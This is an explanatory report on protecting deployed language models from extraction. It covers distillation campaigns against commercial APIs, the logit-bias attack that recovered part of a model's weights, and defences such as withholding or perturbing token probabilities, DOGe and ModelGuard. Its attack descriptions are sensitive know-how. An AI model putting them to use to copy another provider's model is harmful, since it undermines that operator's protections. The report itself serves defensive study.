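# Protecting a deployed language model from extraction without changing or retraining it

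## What extraction is, and what an operator can still change

Model extraction means copying a language model's abilities, or part of its parameters, by querying it and using the replies. A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers set during training. Many companies that build the strongest models keep those numbers on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and get text back. An extractor uses the same API as any customer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that US companies have invested heavily in guarding their weights against theft, and that copying a model through its outputs bypasses those defences.

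Trade secret law may not protect a model from extraction. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the law protects information its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary outputs. The argument for theft is stronger if someone used coordinated proxy accounts to learn more than an ordinary customer could. Much of the protection therefore depends on technical measures and on the operator, meaning whoever runs the deployed model or offers a service built on it.

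### How a served model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The inference software, which is the program that runs the model and serves its replies, turns these scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i, the usual conversion is

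p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting known as temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading candidates, and a high one spreads it out. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 such rounds.

Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text, often only for the few most likely tokens. If the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the reply is "Canberra", the probabilities might also show that "Sydney" came second with 4%, so the customer learns more from a single query than from the text alone.

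Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a task before giving a final answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes these traces as a prime target for extractors because they reflect how the model gets to its answer. Companies typically hide the full trace from users for that reason.

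### Training a student on the replies

The main method of extraction is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely and legitimately distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distillation becomes extraction when someone does it to another company's model without permission.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide the process into three phases. The extractor first prepares prompts that exercise the wanted abilities, then submits them through the API and stores each prompt x with its reply y. The size of the collection depends on the extractor's query budget, which money and rate limits constrain, as does the risk of discovery. In the last phase the extractor trains the student on the stored pairs. For text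 the usual training objective is to minimise

L = − Σ log p(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1))

summed over every position t in every reply. Here p is the student's own probability for the token that the teacher actually wrote at that position, given the prompt and the earlier part of the reply. If the student gave that token a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7. Training adjusts the student's weights, a little at a time, so that the total falls.

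If the API also returns token probabilities, the extractor can train the student to match those as well, so it learns more from each query. If the reply includes a reasoning trace, the trace is part of y, and the student learns the reasoning along with the answer. The student is usually an existing model that is already fluent but lacks some of the teacher's abilities.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the extractor obtains and how much computing power is available for training. The defender cannot control the computing power, so it can only try to limit how many pairs an extractor collects and how much a student learns from each.

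Researchers use "fidelity" to mean how closely a copy matches the original, as in the same group's broader *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). A commercial extractor may not need high fidelity, because a student model that solves the same problems in different words is just as useful. The student's performance on tasks is therefore a better test of a defence.

### Abilities and parameters

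A distilled student has its own weights, which may look nothing like the teacher's. In parameter recovery, the extractor instead wants some of the teacher's parameter values or facts about its internal structure. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but partial recovery is possible, for example from detailed token probabilities.

Their survey of language models also rates, on a four-step scale, how well each family of defences works against each aim. It rates output controls "high" against the copying of abilities and "low" against parameter recovery, and it rates architecture changes "high" against parameter recovery. These ratings are the surveyors' judgements, and some have little evidence behind them. For the "high" rating of output controls, the survey cites two papers, both on watermarks, hidden signals in a model's outputs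 that a detector can find. A watermark may help to show afterwards that someone copied a model, but it does not by itself stop a student model from learning.

Extracting a model's training data or its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) is a different problem, although Zhao and colleagues classify both as model extraction.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gives the clearest early picture of extraction at scale. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, to three Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access from large pools of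 accounts.

The campaigns were large in total, but they averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy software developer could reach honestly. The average doesn't show any differences between accounts.

Anthropic states high confidence in the attribution, based on matching network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, sightings of the same actors by other companies. The metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans. This evidence is fairly specific, but it rests on Anthropic's own logs. The company also uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. The traffic volumes are also uncertain, because the proxy services mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests and someone had to separate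 the two.

The number of exchanges also doesn't measure what a student model learned. DeepSeek had by far the fewest, but it used some of them to have Claude grade answers against a rubric. The grades could then serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Altering the wording of replies is a weak defence against an extractor who wants only a grade.

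Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, from September 2026, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for all three laboratories. It also reports that, in the company's own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. An extractor can therefore lose many of its exchanges and still end up with something useful. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September 2026, describes an effort, begun in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

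### Where an operator can act

A retrofit defence is one that an operator adds around a deployed model without changing its architecture or weights. The model's layers stay the same, and its weights file stays byte-for-byte identical. Examples are a newly trained filter in front of the model, a second model that edits its replies, and a new rule for sampling tokens. Fine-tuning the model to write vaguer reasoning, however briefly, is a structural defence, as is attaching an adapter, which is a small set of extra trained weights.

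Companies do not always separate retrofits from changes to the model itself. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a layered approach of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement, but the training layer is not a retrofit in the strict sense. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. However, in February the company had listed "model-level safeguards" among the measures it was developing, so retrofits may not account for the whole reduction.

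An operator can first act when someone opens an account, by deciding what proof of identity to ask for and how much the account may use. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most.

Next, the operator can inspect a prompt, by itself or together with others from the same or linked accounts, and then answer it, refuse it or flag it for review. An operator can rarely identify extraction from a single prompt, because honest people also ask for worked solutions, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method in its brief has benign uses. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for an expert data analyst with "complete and transparent reasoning", which looks suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of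 coordinated accounts.

While the model is generating a reply, the operator can change how tokens are sampled, either by adjusting their probabilities or by changing the rule for choosing among them. This happens after the model has computed its scores, so the weights and scores stay the same. Most work here aims at anti-distillation, which means altering outputs so that a student model trained on them learns less. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes existing defences of this kind as perturbations of the teacher's sampling distribution.

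After the model has generated a reply, the operator can still decide what to send back. It can drop the token probabilities, withhold or summarise the reasoning trace, or have another program rewrite the reply. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) alters the traces after the teacher model has generated them, both to make them less useful for training and to embed a watermark.

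The last opportunity comes after the copying, when the operator can query a suspect model for signs of the deployed model's outputs. If this test relies on a watermark, the operator must have added it earlier, during sampling or in the returned text.

Some extractors bypass the checks on accounts and queries. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime trained on data that included transcripts bought from vendors. The vendors had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude, and those users may have been genuine. The operator's only defense against a buyer of such transcripts is what it left out of the text or put into it.

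### Two kinds of operator

How much of this an operator can use depends on whether it holds the weights and runs the inference software, or rents a model through another company's API and controls only the prompts, filters and accounts of its own service.

| Point of action | Operator who holds the weights | Operator who rents the model |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Sets the rules for all direct customers | Sets the rules for its own users |
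| Query | Can inspect all traffic to the model | Can inspect prompts sent through its own service |
| Sampling | Can change the probabilities and the draw | Can change only the settings the provider exposes, such as temperature |
| Returned response | Decides what leaves the server | Can filter, shorten or rewrite what it passes on |
| Suspect model | Can test for marks planted in sampling or in the text | Can test for marks planted in the text |

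The first column also covers a company that has fine-tuned a freely downloadable model and serves the result from its own machines. The company did not build the original model, but it can replace the sampling code.

An operator who rents a model, such as a firm offering legal advice on top of someone else's, has less control and also less to protect. An extractor who wants the underlying model's general abilities can go to the provider directly, and the firm cannot prevent that. The firm can protect its own contribution, which is the behaviour that its instructions, documents and filters produce together. Changing the responses is the most promising way to do this. Zhao and colleagues describe such changes as external layers on the API and consider them particularly valuable where nobody can modify the model's internals.

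The renting firm must also protect its API key, the credential that identifies it to the provider. Anthropic reports that proxy services often use keys stolen from legitimate companies. Anyone with a stolen key can query the provider's model without passing through the firm's filters, and the provider attributes that traffic to the firm.

### Three costs

Zhao and colleagues write the defender's problem as choosing the protected model M′ that maximises

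U(M′, honest queries) − λ · E(M′, hostile queries)

where U is usefulness, E is the extractor's success, and λ sets how much usefulness the defender will give up to reduce that success. The formula captures the central trade-off, but a real operator pays in more ways than U records.

The first drawback of a defence is that it can reduce utility, the quality of the model's outputs for honest users. Utility covers both correctness and readability, and a defence can preserve one while damaging the other. Hartman and colleagues criticise earlier anti-distillation methods for this, because they can keep answers accurate while making the reasoning traces worse. A benchmark that checks only final answers would not detect the damage.

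Defences can also burden honest users in ways unrelated to the quality of the text. One measure of this is the false positive rate, the share of honest requests or accounts that a defence wrongly flags as extraction. If a service has a million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, a detector that catches every fraudulent account but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 10,000 honest accounts, nearly three in ten of all those it flags. Some defences also restrict users who haven't been flagged. Anthropic now stops new API accounts from editing the material that precedes Claude's reasoning in a long conversation, because extractors used such edits to expose the reasoning. This restriction also affects developers with innocent reasons for making the edits.

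The third drawback is the extra computation and engineering work. Dropping a field from the API's reply takes almost no computation. Rewriting every response with a second model of similar size could roughly double the work of generating text, and it delays the reply if the rewriter has to wait for the finished draft. Some sampling defences use a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the unknown student, to help estimate what that student would learn. Running the proxy adds computation while the reply is being generated. These defences also require changes to the inference software, which the operator's engineers must maintain through every later upgrade.

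## Why structural defences are costly to deploy

Zhao and colleagues divide the defences that protect a model's abilities and parameters into two kinds. Architectural defences change the model's internal structure, while output control changes only its replies. They argue that output control is easier to deploy because an operator can add it to a model already in service. They think architectural defences suit new models best, because they often require extensive changes to the model. They urge researchers to concentrate on defences that need neither structural changes nor retraining.

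This is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues give no deployment costs for either kind. One of their two architectural examples, TransLinkGuard, also addresses a different problem from copying a model through an API. It alters a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates tokens to one another) to protect models running on customers' own devices, where an attacker may have physical access to the hardware. Zhao and colleagues also credit TransLinkGuard with minimal computational overhead, so the difficulty they have in mind must be changing the model rather than running it afterwards.

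Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, are more critical of output control. They rate both defensive training and output perturbation "partially effective". Their objections to defensive training are that it requires heavy computation, scales poorly and may reduce accuracy. Their table lists output perturbation as degrading utility, being vulnerable to adaptive attackers and requiring extra computation at inference, when the model produces a reply. These are again survey authors' judgements, but they suggest that an operator may simply be choosing between heavy computation once, before release, and a little extra with every reply.

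### Teachers that mislead their students

The first teachers deliberately made hard to distil were classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes and return a score for each class. Like token probabilities, the scores for the wrong classes help a student, for example by showing that a cat looks more like a dog than like a lorry. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced a "nasty teacher", trained to keep the correct class on top while pushing its scores as far as possible from those of an ordinary network. The training measures this distance with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The teacher still gives the right label, but its other scores mislead a student that learns from them.

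A year later, *Distilling the Undistillable* (2022) showed that a student could still recover knowledge from such a teacher's scores. The defence also offers little protection to an API that returns only text, since the student has no scores to copy.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, adapted the idea to text. DOGe (Defensive Output Generation) retrains only the teacher's final layer, which converts the model's last internal representation into a score for every token. The rest of the model stays frozen. Training minimises

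L = L(task) − λ · (1/N) Σ KL(P ‖ Q(i))

where L(task) is the ordinary training loss on correct text, P is the teacher's distribution over the next token, Q(i) is the distribution of proxy student i, and N is the number of proxies. (Li and colleagues print a plus sign before λ, but they describe maximising the divergence, which requires a minus.) The second term applies only to tokens in the reasoning and not to those in the final answer. The teacher therefore learns to reason in ways that a small model would find improbable, while still reaching the right answer. A student trained on this text spends its updates imitating odd steps that do little for its performance on the task.

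Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that students will get worse, but it assumes that the proxies represent the students an extractor would use. Their experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers defended two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, by training each model's final layer for 100 steps of 128 examples. They then distilled the defended teachers into students of about 1 billion parameters. The table gives the changes for the 7-billion-parameter teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in percentage points. GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and ARC and CommonsenseQA test commonsense reasoning.

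| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Student, Llama-3.2-1B | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Student, Gemma-3-1B | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

The defensive training used only GSM8K problems, so the effect on the other three benchmarks is impressive. Unfortunately, Li and colleagues describe the students' baseline in two ways, as a student distilled from the undefended teacher and as the student before any distillation. If the first description is right, the defence removes some of what the extractor would have gained, but if the second is right, distilling from the defended teacher made the student worse than it was before.

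A later reproduction was much less favourable to DOGe. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, ran DOGe's official code and tuned its main settings. In some runs, the teacher's accuracy fell to about 31%. The usable runs left the teacher at 83 to 87% and the student at 55 to 57%. With ordinary sampling and no defence, the teacher scored roughly 90% on GSM8K and the student 58 to 60%. The same student scored 43.5% without distillation. Under DOGe, then, the teacher lost several points while the student kept most of its gain from distillation. The student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama, larger than those in the original tests, which may account for some of the difference. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, found that DOGe's effect also varies with the method of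 extraction.

The defended teacher's reasoning also reads differently. In a successful example from Li and colleagues, the reasoning stays coherent but contains many more negative and low-confidence words. In a failed one, the teacher mixes languages and inserts meaningless words before reaching the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, classified between 19% and 31% of traces as unnatural, depending on the benchmark. These figures are rough. The sample was 30 traces per benchmark, none of the four reported percentages can result from one verdict per trace, and Li and colleagues give no rate for the undefended teacher.

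DOGe is most useful for models that show their reasoning traces, because its training is meant to spoil a part of the output that extractors never see if the operator hides the trace. However, customers who are shown the full trace also have to read the altered reasoning.

### Three models in place of one

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the deployed model with an ensemble of three image classifiers and averages their class probabilities on every request. The classifiers have different architectures, and each is distilled from the original model. Each is also trained against a simulated extractor, which trains a clone on the classifier's answers to distorted versions of the training images. The classifier is then updated to stay close to the original model while moving away from the clone. An extractor's copy works best when it shares the defended model's architecture,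 so mixing architectures leaves the extractor with no single one to match.

The results depend heavily on what the API returns. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an extractor who received full probabilities built a clone with 87.4% accuracy from the undefended model and 40.7% from MISLEADER. When the API returned only the chosen label, the clones reached 84.7% and 71.0%. The ensemble scored 95.5%, slightly above the original model's 94.9%.

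Cheng and colleagues tested no language models. A text-only API resembles their label-only case more closely, and there the protection was modest. Applying the method to a large language model would also take a lot of computation. An operator would have to distil the model three times, with a simulated extractor each time, and then run all three resulting models for every token. The three would also need a common vocabulary so that the operator could average their probabilities directly. Even for their small classifiers, Cheng and colleagues name training overhead as something to reduce.

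### What deployment costs

One DOGe training run takes little compute because it covers 12,800 examples and updates a single layer, although the frozen teacher and the proxy must still process all the text. But Li and colleagues admit that λ is hard to set and requires an extensive search, so an operator will probably need more than one run. Protection was modest at a third of their default value, and at about three times the default the scores of both teacher and student fell to near zero. The teacher's score alone is not enough to judge a value, so for each serious candidate the operator must also generate new replies, train a student on them and test that student.

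The operator must then evaluate the changed model again. No source gives a price for this, so what follows is reasoning. Earlier test results apply only to the model that was tested, and a new final layer can change the probability of any token, including those that begin a refusal. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on four benchmarks but report no safety tests. Wang and Luan tabulate results in which fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for role-play lowered its average score on three safety benchmarks from 95.1 to 83.3. That training had a different purpose and changed other parts of the model, so the figure does not predict DOGe's effect, but it does show that an operator cannot assume safety behaviour will survive a small amount of training. Wang and Luan also warn that a defence against one threat can weaken a model against another.

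Output controls can require as much testing as structural defences. A sampling rule that changes token probabilities throughout a reply, for example, can alter the model's behaviour as much as a retrained final layer. Output control has a clear advantage when it only withholds information, such as token probabilities, because the text stays the same and earlier test results still apply.

A structural defence may stop existing customers' prompts and software from working. There are no published measurements of this for a deployed service, and the only hints are the 2.4-point loss on ARC and the share of unnatural traces. Average scores can also hide the damage. A customer may have spent months adjusting prompts to one version of a model, or may have software that expects answers in a particular format, and an average gain of one point on mathematics does not help if these stop working. The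 operator then has to announce the change, answer complaints and keep the old version running for a while, during which an extractor can query it.

The best figures available are for latency and memory, and structural defences do better on both. DOGe replaces a layer with another of the same size, so each token takes the same computation as before. A reply will still take more computation if the misleading reasoning is longer, as redundant checking would make it, but Li and colleagues don't report lengths. Dao and colleagues timed two other defences on one H100 processor, with 64 requests at a time: their own trained adapter and antidistillation sampling, a retrofit that queries a proxy student as the model writes its reply.

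| Set-up | Time per batch | Tokens per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended teacher | 25.8 s | 828.5 | 20.07 GB |
| Trained adapter | 31.5 s | 708.3 | 20.24 GB |
| Antidistillation sampling | 89.2 s | 465.1 | 39.28 GB |

The adapter took about a fifth longer per batch than the undefended teacher, and the retrofit took almost three and a half times as long. Part of the retrofit's delay came from slower generation, but its replies also seem to have been nearly twice as long. Multiplying time by speed gives about 41,000 tokens per batch for the retrofit and 21,000 for the undefended teacher. The test paired a 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The same proxy would add proportionally less overhead to a much larger teacher.

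Finally, the operator has to repeat most of this for every variant of the model. This is also an inference from how DOGe works. A final layer takes as input the internal representations of one particular model, so a layer trained for the large version will not work in the small one, and fine-tuning for a customer may also shift those representations. An operator with four variants and three candidate values of λ for each would train twelve final layers and at least twelve test students. The simplest form of DOGe also requires a proxy that shares the teacher's vocabulary. A developer with a family of models probably has one, but a company serving a single model with an unusual vocabulary may not. In Li and colleagues' tests, a second proxy changed the results by less than one point, so one per family may be enough.

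### Borderline cases

DOGe fits poorly into the division that Zhao and colleagues propose, because it changes the weights but not the architecture, and its effect shows only in the replies. Liu and colleagues classify it as response modification, alongside methods that never change the weights. That classification suits research on what an extractor receives, but the change to the weights matters more to someone deciding whether to deploy DOGe. Training even one layer is a structural defence, and an operator who rents a model cannot do it.

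Still, DOGe is easier to reverse than most retraining. Li and colleagues point out that a provider can store both versions of the final layer and switch between them without changing the rest of the model. In principle, verified customers could keep the original layer while new accounts get the defensive one. The provider would then have to test and support both versions, and an extractor who gained access to a verified account would receive undefended replies.

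A trained adapter on a frozen model is even closer to a retrofit, and it is unusually easy to switch off. The original weights file does not change, and in Dao and colleagues' design the operator can set the adapter's strength to zero, which restores the original model exactly. But the adapter still counts as a structural defence, because each model needs its own adapter training run and the operator needs to test the combined system at the chosen strength.

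Adversarial training folded into the next planned release is also a structural defence. It does not protect the model now in service, but it may be the cheapest way to get such a defence. OpenAI already counts model training among its layers of protection against distillation.

### When a structural defence is worth the cost

On compute alone, structural defences are the better choice for any large service. At the speeds Dao and colleagues measured, antidistillation sampling needs 78% more processor time per token than undefended generation. Suppose that defensive training, including failed runs and test students, takes 1,000 processor-hours and adds nothing per request. The sampling defence would use that much extra time after about 1,280 processor-hours of ordinary generation, which a service with 1,280 processors does in an hour. Even if training took a hundred times as much processor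 time, the sampling defence would overtake it within days at that service. A small service with one or two processors would take weeks or months to reach even the original 1,280 hours.

So compute is a weak reason for a large operator to avoid structural defences. The stronger reasons are the repeated evaluations, the disruption to customers and the delay while extraction continues. Much of that burden disappears when the operator is about to release a new model anyway, because it has to run the full set of evaluations and customers have to adapt to a new version even without a defence. The operator still has to search for a suitable λ, train the test students and accept any loss of quality. A smaller problem is that if the new model turns out worse at something, the engineers have to train and test a version without the defence to find out whether the defence caused it.

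## Limiting the scores and probabilities an API returns

The cheapest retrofit defence is to return fewer token probabilities, or none. An operator can also round them or add noise.

### What probabilities add to the text

Suppose a prompt ends with "Take the tablets" and the teacher has four plausible next tokens. A student that has learned nothing about tablets gives each of them 25%. When the student trains on text, each token's score changes in proportion to its target minus the student's probability. The target is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for the others. If the API returns probabilities, the extractor can use those as the targets instead. The table compares the two kinds of target for a reply in which the teacher happened to write "after".

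| Next token | Teacher's probability | Change when training on "after" | Change when training on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| with | 50% | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| after | 25% | +0.75 | 0 |
| before | 15% | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| twice | 10% | −0.25 | −0.15 |

Training on the sampled token makes the student less likely to choose "with", even though "with" is the teacher's most likely choice. Over many replies such errors cancel out, and the average change is the one in the last column. So the student can learn the same thing from text, but more slowly. Someone who repeated the prompt 100 times and counted the replies could estimate the 50% for "with" with a standard error of about five percentage points, while an API that returns probabilities gives the exact figure in a single reply.

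*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) compared extraction using full scores with extraction using labels alone on image classifiers, with 50,000 queries in each case. On a set of 200 bird species, a student model reached 71.3% accuracy from full scores and 49.1% from labels. On the easier CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.3% and 83.5%. The scores probably matter more for the birds because many species look alike, so the runner-up species are informative.

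### How scores exposed part of the weights

In 2024, token probabilities also turned out to reveal some of a model's parameters. The final layer computes the token scores z from the last internal representation g, which is a list of h numbers:

z = W · g

The model computes its token scores from W, a table of weights with one row per token and h columns, where h is the hidden dimension. One version of Llama has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so every list of 32,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns in different proportions. Once someone has collected enough complete lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of linearly independent lists equals h. The lists also reveal W itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

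In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. Recovering W cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering W would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions were correct.

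Stealing W exposes only a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, W holds about 131 million numbers, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to reach deeper layers, though knowing the hidden dimension does help a rival guess a model's size. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that complete scores can also reveal a bottleneck in the layer beneath.

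The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned complete lists, so they reconstructed them by combining token probabilities with logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Users on OpenAI's developer forum noticed in early March 2024. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one reported that the setting still influenced the text but no longer changed the returned probabilities. Customers could therefore no longer choose which tokens they saw, although a user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, mentioned that they could now see the 20 most likely tokens instead of five.

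Separating the two features makes this attack about ten times as expensive, according to Carlini and colleagues, but does not prevent it. Removing logit bias altogether would be safer, but developers use it to constrain what a model writes, and OpenAI still offers it on some models. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve part of that use. Carlini and colleagues also considered capping the number of logit-bias queries per prompt, but the operator would have to pool records of all users' queries, which is a privacy risk.

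### Withholding or rounding the scores

OpenAI's strongest models now return no token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with reasoning switched off, and they cannot switch it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide presents this as a compatibility issue and does not mention extraction.

Honest customers lose useful information when an API withholds probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) recommends token probabilities for classification, for checking whether a retrieved document answers a question, for autocomplete and for measuring perplexity (how well a model predicts a text). In one example, a model labels a headline about a tennis champion's orchestral debut, giving Art a probability of 97.23% and Sports 1.39%. A customer can accept labels whose probability is above some threshold and send the rest to a person. Without scores,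 the customer cannot do this or check calibration (whether answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time). The customer can instead repeat the request and count the answers, but each repetition costs money. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer asks for other ways to score confidence.

Returning only the top few probabilities still supports autocomplete and most classification. It breaks evaluations that need the probability of one particular answer, because that answer may not be on the list. The extractor loses little information, since in the tablets example the top two tokens already cover 75% of the probability. Even a short list can reveal something about the model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues could tell from one reply which number format a model used for its scores. That information has little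 value, but the operator did not mean to disclose it.

Rounding probabilities protects a model less than one might expect. When Tang and colleagues rounded class probabilities to one decimal place, the best student model's accuracy on Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, fell only from 83.0% to 81.8%. Rounding this coarse also hurts customers. Probabilities of 97% and 99.9% both become 1.0, so nobody can set a threshold between them, and the probabilities of unlikely tokens become zero, which makes perplexity impossible to compute. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports that lower precision also doesn't reliably protect against attacks that reconstruct a network's weights mathematically.

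*Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) compares how well these options prevent a narrower leak, in which a service's scores reveal the type and size of its adapter. Rounding and hiding the lower scores left the leak essentially unchanged. Returning only the label removed the leak but reduced utility by 0.167.

### ModelGuard: the most misleading scores within a limit

Instead of withholding scores, an operator can return wrong ones. ModelGuard treats this as an optimisation problem. If y is the true list of class probabilities and ŷ the list that the API returns, it chooses ŷ to make the extractor's error as large as possible, subject to

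Σ |ŷ(k) − y(k)| ≤ ε

The most likely class must stay on top, and the numbers must still be valid probabilities.

Tang and colleagues built two versions of ModelGuard. ModelGuard-W is designed for an extractor that trains on the scores as received, and it uses linear programming to find the most damaging list of scores to return. ModelGuard-S is designed for an extractor that tries to work out the true scores. It keeps a set of stored lists for each class and answers every query with the earliest stored list within ε of the true one. If none is close enough, it returns the true list and stores it. Many different images therefore get identical scores, and the extractor can at best estimate the average of their true scores.

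The table gives the accuracy of the best student that any of the tested attacks produced, with ε at 1.0.

| What the API returned | Caltech256 | Birds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 87.9% |
| Rounded scores | 81.8% | 66.3% | 64.8% | 87.4% |
| ModelGuard-W | 80.8% | 67.7% | 62.5% | 85.6% |
| ModelGuard-S | 75.2% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 85.4% |
| Label only | 75.8% | 53.3% | 61.2% | 86.2% |

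Altering the scores but keeping the top answer cannot protect a model better than returning that answer alone, because an extractor can ignore the scores. ModelGuard-S's apparent advantage over label-only replies on three of the four sets is therefore an artefact. The best attack on label-only replies averaged the labels of several distorted copies of each image, and an extractor could do the same against ModelGuard-S, which leaves the labels intact.

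ModelGuard-S still gives customers some scores, but these may be of little use. An ε of 1.0 lets the defence move half of the total probability, so a true confidence of 97% could be returned as 47%. A customer who applies a confidence threshold could not rely on such scores.

Tang and colleagues tested only image classifiers. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an operator could apply the same approach to a language model's top token probabilities without changing the text.

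### Keyed noise against parameter recovery

In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) try to conceal a model's hidden dimension from the 2024 attack. Their main difficulty is that simple noise doesn't conceal it. If the API adds fresh random noise to every reply, an extractor can repeat each prompt and average the noise away, which began to work at around 40 repetitions. If the noise is the same for all prompts, the extractor can still find the dimension. The researchers also tried sorting the noise into the same order as the scores, to keep the most likely tokens on top, but the sorted noise itself revealed the dimension.

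Their solution derives the noise from the model's last internal representation and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging repeats achieves nothing, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Before adding it, the defence transforms the scores:

z′ = softplus(α · z) + noise, where softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x))

This preserves the order of the scores but widens the gaps between high ones, so the noise is less likely to change which token ranks first. The multiplier α varies randomly between 1 and 4 across prompts. In the recommended version, a quarter of the tokens receive Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

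On Mistral-7B, with 10,000 prompts, this version withstood every attack that Boyle and colleagues tried. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 57.78% to 56.55%. With noise but no transformation, it fell to between 44.75% and 55.28%. Accuracy fell because the model chose its tokens from the altered scores. An operator could presumably avoid the loss by altering only the scores it returns.

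However, the defence badly distorts the returned probabilities. On average, it moved half of the probability to different tokens, as much as ModelGuard allows in its worst case. The token rankings stay fairly accurate (94% agreement among the top 50), but the probabilities are no longer well calibrated. Boyle and colleagues did not measure any student models, and a student could still learn a good deal from the order of the tokens. The defence makes most sense for an operator whose customers need long lists of ranked scores, since major providers have already removed the queries that made the original attack possible.

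### Caliber: setting the noise across many models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, return to the copying of abilities and address a practical problem with noise. An amount that barely affects one model can ruin another, so an operator with many models has to tune each by hand. Caliber measures the gap between the two highest scores on a validation set and takes the median, S. If σ² is the variance of the noise, its relative strength is

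v = σ² / S²

As v rises, accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve from its normal level towards chance. The operator fits this curve once, chooses how much accuracy to leave, and reads the required noise from the curve. If the median gap is 4 and the curve gives v = 0.25, σ is 2.

Wang and colleagues tested eight language models, one vision-language model and 25 combinations of image classifier and dataset. When they fitted a separate curve for each model, accuracy differed from the target by an average of 0.6 to 1.4%. Using a curve fitted on other models avoids this step but is less exact, with an average error of 8.2% for language models on MMLU.

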